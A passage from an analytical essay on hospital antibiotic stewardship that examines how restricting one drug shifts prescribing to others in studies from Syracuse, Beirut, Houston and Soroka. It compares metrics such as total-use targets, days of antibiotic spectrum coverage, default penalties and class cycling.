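| Ceftriaxone | 103.7 | 159.6 | 127.0 |
| Meropenem | 21.5 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 19.7 | 20.3 | 15.9 |
| Levofloxacin | 13.1 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| Total of these drugs | 324.3 | 302.9 | 247.5 |

By 2024, piperacillin-tazobactam use had fallen by 91%. The combined rise in cefepime and ceftriaxone use equalled 89% of the lost piperacillin-tazobactam days, not counting any extra metronidazole. In 2025 that share was 45%, so measured replacement would have been about twice as high in an evaluation ending in 2024 as in one ending in 2025.

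Cefepime's diversion share in 2024 was about 43%, close to the 45% in Virginia when piperacillin-tazobactam ran out, but ceftriaxone's was 46%, compared with 12% in Virginia. Virginia's figures cover only abdominal infections. Doctors there also seem to have avoided calling the stewardship team, whereas in Syracuse the pharmacist called the doctors.

*Pseudomonas* became easier to treat. In 2025, 96% was susceptible to piperacillin-tazobactam and 96% to cefepime, even though doctors used far more cefepime than in 2022. Geneva and colleagues suggest that piperacillin-tazobactam had been selecting for mechanisms that protect the bacterium against both drugs. This is plausible, but the original drop from 95% to 77% happened while use was flat, so something else also affected susceptibility. The hospital raised its cefepime doses at the same time.

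The main statistical support is a perfect rank correlation between piperacillin-tazobactam use in each of four years and susceptibility a year later. By chance alone, four pairs would show a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve, so the reported *P* value of less than 0.001 is far too small. Geneva and colleagues don't report *C. difficile* rates, which matter because the replacements were cephalosporins.

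Makassed General Hospital in Beirut wanted to reduce its use of tigecycline, a broad-spectrum antibiotic that Lebanese doctors reserved for bacteria resistant to nearly all other antibiotics. Members of its stewardship team joined daily ward rounds and could change a drug or shorten a course after discussing it with the prescriber. Moghnieh, Abdallah and colleagues (2020) report in *The effect of an antibiotic stewardship program on tigecycline use* that average use fell by 55% from its 2012–13 level. The share of patients who took the drug for more than ten days fell from 36% to 18%.

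Use of carbapenems and colistin, which the team also wanted to reduce, fell as well. But use of piperacillin-tazobactam and third- and fourth-generation cephalosporins rose across the hospital. Moghnieh and colleagues attribute the rise to the hospital's many complicated cases, and argue that piperacillin-tazobactam promotes less resistance than the alternatives. They don't report how large the increases were, so the diversion shares are unknown.

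Deaths among patients on tigecycline fell from 45.1% to 20.7%, which looks like a triumph. However, the drug now went mainly to patients with skin and abdominal infections, who were much less likely to die. If the death rates for approved and unapproved uses had stayed the same, this change of patients alone would have brought the overall rate down to about 25%. Moghnieh and colleagues did not follow the patients with pneumonia or sepsis who would once have received tigecycline and now received something else. Those are the patients whose results would show whether the substitution helped. (It may well have done, since the FDA had warned that tigecycline raises the risk of death.)

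From late 2010, the fourth hospital, the MD Anderson cancer centre in Houston, emailed doctors when a patient reached a fifth day on any of six drugs, including meropenem, tigecycline and vancomycin. The email asked them to stop the drug if it was unnecessary or record a reason for continuing. *Implementation of an Automated Antibiotic Time-out at a Comprehensive Cancer Center* (Tverdek, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average course of meropenem became about a day shorter and that its use fell by 43.5 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. On the same measure, use of piperacillin-tazobactam rose by 32.5 and ceftazidime by 6.5. Together those rises equal 90% of the fall in meropenem use, or 38% of the combined fall across the six drugs.

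Shorter courses account for only about half of the drop in meropenem use. Dividing days of therapy by average course length gives about 21 courses per 1,000 patient-days before the change and 18 after it, so doctors also started meropenem less often. The email came only on day five, so the lectures that preceded it may explain the fall in new courses.

Some of the "shorter" courses may not have meant shorter treatment. A patient who switches from meropenem to piperacillin-tazobactam on day five and continues for another week adds a five-day course to the meropenem average. Tverdek and colleagues recognised the shift as squeezing the balloon but thought it desirable, because the two replacements were the most reliable drugs of their kind against *Pseudomonas* at their hospital. Multidrug-resistant *Pseudomonas* became less common, while infections with ESBL producers increased slightly. The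 hospital changed its *C. difficile* test during the study, so the team could not properly compare rates of that infection.

### Why some cuts needed more replacement than others

Reviewing individual prescriptions doesn't by itself prevent replacement. Specialists or pharmacists reviewed them at Soroka, Syracuse and Beirut, and use of other drugs still rose at two of the three. Which drugs the programme covers seems to matter more. In Beirut, use of every drug the team targeted fell, and the increase was in drugs it had not targeted. Soroka's rules covered nearly every broad-spectrum drug except ceftriaxone.

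The other important difference is whether the patient still needed treatment. An unnecessary prescription, or the last three days of a ten-day course that could have been seven, needs no replacement. Soroka's authorisations expired after three days, and heads of department received a daily list of everyone who had been on antibiotics for more than five, whatever the drug. Those rules mostly remove days from the ends of courses. In Syracuse the pharmacist changed the first drug for patients who were going to be treated anyway, so most of the days lost from one drug had to be replaced with days on another. These are only four hospitals, and they differ in many other ways.

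Reviewing cases takes staff. *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital* (de With, Allerberger and colleagues, 2016), the German Society for Infectious Diseases' guideline, recommends at least half a full-time post for every 250 beds, or about two posts for a hospital of Soroka's size. It describes a Maryland hospital's programme that cost about $200,000 a year and at first saved about $1 million a year. When the hospital ended the programme after seven years, spending on these drugs rose by about $2 million within two years. The Houston hospital had also tried personal feedback in its intensive care units, but this took too much work, so the hospital used the email instead.

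### A target for total use

Under a target for total antibiotic use, switching a patient from levofloxacin to ceftriaxone does not lower the hospital's total. The total falls only if doctors stop treatment earlier or do not start it.

In the small model, this target is the same flat charge on every course. It lowers every drug's score equally, so doctors keep prescribing A until the charge exceeds 10, and then they treat nobody. If the hospital also penalises resistance, doctors still prefer B to the other two. A total-use target therefore avoids a harmful switch only if it replaces the narrower penalty. If the hospital keeps both, the target limits how much doctors prescribe but doesn't change which drug they choose.

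Because courses on a ward vary in length, hospitals can also meet a target for days of therapy by shortening them, which is safer than leaving patients untreated. If 100 patients each take an antibiotic for seven days, cutting every course to five saves 200 days of therapy, about the same as leaving 29 patients untreated. A target measured in days counts both kinds of saving, while one measured in prescriptions, like the English payments for GPs, does not count shorter courses. Treatment can often be reduced. De With and colleagues advise reassessing it after 48 to 72 hours, and cite observational studies in which doctors failed to narrow or stop it in 20% to 60% of cases.

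The main objection is that some of the treatment no longer given may have been necessary. The best evidence that total use can fall a long way without a visible replacement comes from Soroka, but Ziv-On and colleagues don't report deaths, readmissions or failed treatments. Use there fell by 24 doses per 100 patient-days, and we don't know whether some of those doses would have gone to people who needed them. The English study of complications could not rule out a modest harm either.

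A hospital could reduce this risk by leaving the first three days of treatment out of the count. The feverish 78-year-old could then have her first antibiotic without affecting the total, and the target would apply only once the laboratory had reported. The count would have to continue when a patient changed drugs. In Houston, days were counted separately for each drug, and only for the six on the list, so switching to piperacillin-tazobactam on day four avoided the email. The Soroka list prevented this by counting days on any antibiotic.

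### Giving every drug a weight

A weighted index covers the same drugs as a total-use target but penalises some more heavily than others. The simplest version uses the World Health Organization's Access, Watch and Reserve groups. A hospital adds up the days of therapy in each group and reports each group's share of the total, as in *Antimicrobial Consumption and Prescribing Patterns in Hospitalized Children*.

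Three groups are too few to detect most of the substitutions that matter in hospitals. *Interventions to Improve Antibiotic Use in Hospitals with Different Levels of Complexity*, a Colombian study, chose four drugs to monitor: ceftriaxone, piperacillin-tazobactam, ciprofloxacin and meropenem. All four are in the Watch group, so switching a patient from one to another does not change each group's share of the hospital's antibiotic use. The shift from piperacillin-tazobactam to ceftriaxone in Syracuse would therefore not have registered.

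Spectrum scores are finer. The best known is days of antibiotic spectrum coverage (DASC). Suzuki, Heintz and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking antibiotic de-escalation using a novel metric*, explain that each drug's score reflects its activity against 11 ordinary kinds of bacteria and 5 patterns of acquired resistance. A drug gets one point for each that it covers, up to a maximum of 16. The index multiplies the score by the days of treatment and adds up the results:

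DASC = (days of drug 1 × its score) + (days of drug 2 × its score) + …

Maeda, Nakata and colleagues (2022), in *Days of Antibiotic Spectrum Coverage Trends and Assessment*, give cefazolin, a first-generation cephalosporin, a score of 3 and meropenem a score of 12. Suppose a patient with a bloodstream infection receives meropenem for three days, until the laboratory identifies a *Staphylococcus aureus* that cefazolin can treat, and then receives cefazolin for eleven days. Her days of antibiotic spectrum coverage (DASC) total (3 × 12) + (11 × 3) = 69. The table compares this with giving either drug throughout.

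| Treatment | Days of therapy | DASC | Average score per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cefazolin for 14 days | 14 | 42 | 3 |
| Meropenem for 3 days, then cefazolin for 11 | 14 | 69 | 4.9 |
| Meropenem for 14 days | 14 | 168 | 12 |

At Maeda and colleagues' hospital in Tokyo, patients with positive blood cultures had an average DASC of 157 and an average score per day of 7.9.

The index has picked up changes that a plain count missed. Suzuki, Heintz and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking antimicrobial stewardship activities beyond days of therapy (DOT)*, followed a veterans' hospital in Iowa from 2017 to 2021. Total days of therapy showed no trend, but DASC declined, and the average score per day fell by about one point, while fluoroquinolone use fell by 54% and ceftriaxone use rose by 37%. *Feasibility and utility of the days of antibiotic spectrum coverage (DASC)* (Kawamura, Suzuki and colleagues,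 2025) uses surveillance data from 1,833 Japanese hospitals. Fluoroquinolones ranked fifth among antibiotic classes by days of therapy and second by DASC.

DASC can fall without prescribing becoming narrower. *Application of DASC and AUSC metrics in evaluating antimicrobial stewardship interventions* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stewardship programme in an intensive care unit in Nanjing. After the programme began, the median patient's DASC fell from 219.5 to 135, but the average score per day stayed at about 9.2. Patients spent 11 days in hospital instead of 15, so they had less time to accumulate points. After adjustment for length of stay, days of therapy were still about 17% lower, but there was no sign that doctors had chosen narrower drugs.

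Because the index is a single sum, a hospital can also offset more use of one drug with less use of another. Fourteen days of meropenem adds 168 points, the same as four 14-day courses of cefazolin, so a hospital could add one course of meropenem, drop four of cefazolin and report no change. The points measure how many kinds of bacteria a drug acts on rather than how much harm it does, so harm could change even if the index does not. In Iowa, the combined use of ampicillin-sulbactam and amoxicillin-clavulanate rose by 12% while DASC fell, and amoxicillin-clavulanate seems to be one of the riskier drugs for *C. difficile*. Neither the Tokyo study nor the Iowa one tested whether a lower DASC goes with less resistance or fewer *C. difficile* infections.

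A drug's breadth score also stays the same when the harm it does changes. A fluoroquinolone does more to spread *C. difficile* where ribotype 027 is common than where that strain has disappeared, but it gets the same score in both places.

Specialists don't fully agree on the scores either. Kawamura and colleagues report that different studies have given the combination cefoperazone-sulbactam from 9 to 11 points, and they settled conflicting and missing scores by discussion. *Assessment of antibiotic utilization patterns in an Indian Level-1 Trauma Center* describes a version of the scale rebuilt around 12 bacteria common at that centre, which makes the score more useful there but harder to compare with scores from elsewhere. A rival scale, the Antibiotic Spectrum Index, gives ampicillin 2 points and azithromycin 4. In *Evaluating the antibiotic spectrum index in a stewardship-focused clinical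 trial*, a child with pneumonia who takes both drugs in a day scores 6 for that day and moves from the "narrow" category to the "broad" one.

Small errors in the weights may not matter much. In the three-drug example, the true external harms of A, B and drug C are 4, 6 and 2. Doctors choose drug C as long as its weight is more than 1.5 points below A's and more than half a point below B's. Weights of 3.6, 2.6 and 2 would be enough, although B's weight is then less than half its true harm. Ranking the drugs in the wrong order is much worse. If B has the narrowest spectrum and the index gives the drugs weights of 4, 1 and 2, everyone moves to B. A hospital that bases its weights on breadth should therefore check whether any narrow drug has a bad record for *C. difficile*, starting with clindamycin, and raise that drug's weight by hand.

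### Watching the replacements

A hospital can also leave the penalty unchanged and closely monitor the likely replacements. If it restricts fluoroquinolones, for example, it would track ceftriaxone, piperacillin-tazobactam and the carbapenems separately, along with total use, which shows how many courses were not replaced. For each drug, it would track the resistance that drug is most likely to promote, such as ESBL-producing *E. coli* for ceftriaxone. It would count *C. difficile* infections whichever drugs it had restricted.

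de With and colleagues give this kind of surveillance their highest grade of recommendation. They want figures on drug use at least once a year and preferably every quarter, for individual wards as well as the whole hospital, and figures on resistance at least once a year. One stated purpose is to catch "indiscriminate compensatory use" of other classes. They also warn that restrictions often work only for a time, and advise hospitals to give them an end date.

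Data on drug use give the earliest warning. A Cochrane review cited by de With and colleagues found that prescribing often changes within a month of an intervention, while effects on bacteria usually take about six months. Changes in *C. difficile* take even longer to detect in most hospitals because there are few infections. The extra ceftriaxone used in Syracuse in 2024, about 7,000 days of treatment, was noticeable without statistical analysis.

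The hospital also has to decide in advance what would make it change the policy. In Syracuse, the rule is to stop recommending a drug as first-line treatment when fewer than 80% of the relevant bacteria are susceptible to it. Between 2022 and 2024, as ceftriaxone use rose by half, the share of *E. coli* susceptible to it fell from 89% to 84%. Chance could just about explain that drop. But if the trend is real, resistance could nearly double, from 11% to 20%, before the rule required anyone to act, and resistance can be slow to fall again. A limit on the replacement's use would trigger action sooner. The hospital could, for instance, agree to review the policy if the increase in days of ceftriaxone exceeded half the decrease in days of piperacillin-tazobactam.

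Surveillance can mislead if the measurements change. In Houston, recorded *C. difficile* infections rose sharply when the laboratory adopted a more sensitive test. Surveillance can also cover the wrong patients. In Beirut, researchers tracked people who still received tigecycline but not those who had moved to other drugs. Monitoring also imposes no penalty itself, so, like a periodic update to an algorithm's objective, it helps only if someone has the authority to change the rule and uses that authority.

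### A default price for poorly understood drugs

If a hospital has no good estimate of a drug's harm, leaving the harm out in effect assumes it is zero. A default penalty uses a cautious guess instead, until there is better evidence. The argument for this comes from the small model, not from hospital results.

Suppose the hospital knows every harm in the three-drug example except B's effect on *C. difficile*. If it enters zero for that effect, B scores 8 and ranks first. If it enters 1, the figure for both A and drug C, B scores 7, which is still higher than drug C's 6.5. Doctors choose drug C only if the default value is above 1.5. An average of the known drugs' figures can therefore be too low, and the default should probably come from the upper end of the plausible range.

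If B's true *C. difficile* harm is only 1, its net value is 7, and the cautious default of sending patients to drug C instead loses 0.5 per course. If the harm is 5, as in the original example, the default gains 3.5 per course. If those are the only two possibilities, the default is worthwhile whenever the chance that the harm is 5 exceeds one in eight.

Piperacillin-tazobactam would have been a candidate for a moderate penalty when British and American hospitals were moving patients to it from cephalosporins. Nobody would have had to believe the drug was dangerous to justify the penalty, which might have led hospitals to give more patients narrower-spectrum antibiotics or none. Tigecycline is another candidate. It reached Lebanon in 2006, and the FDA issued warnings about deaths in 2010 and 2013. In 2012 and 2013, 81% of the patients who received it in Beirut had infections for which the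 FDA had not approved it.

The objection to a high default penalty is that a new drug will always look poorly understood, and doctors can't learn what it does without using it. A high default penalty on a drug for highly resistant infections could also harm the few patients with no alternative. The hospital could waive the penalty when laboratory tests show that nothing else will work, and set a date for replacing the default with an estimate from its own records.

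### Rotating and mixing classes

Some hospitals have tried to limit the damage from any one drug by cycling drug classes on a schedule. They withdraw one class for a few months, use another, and later change back, hoping that resistance to the first class will decline while it is out of use. Mixing is an alternative in which doctors give different classes to different patients at the same time.

de With and colleagues advise against scheduled cycling as a way to reverse serious resistance or control outbreaks of resistant bacteria, and give that advice their highest grade. They do allow a planned, temporary change of class in response to a particular problem, and say there is evidence that balanced use of several classes can limit resistance. Their search of the literature ended in April 2012, so later studies may have changed the picture.

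The model suggests why mixing might do better. If a drug's harm per course doubles when its use doubles, splitting 100 courses evenly between two similar drugs causes half the harm of giving all 100 of one. Cycling loses some or all of that gain because most patients are on the same class at any one time. Mixing loses it too if a single plasmid carries resistance to both drugs. Neither schedule takes account of *C. difficile*, so three months with a cephalosporin as the standard drug could cause more colitis even if resistance did not rise.
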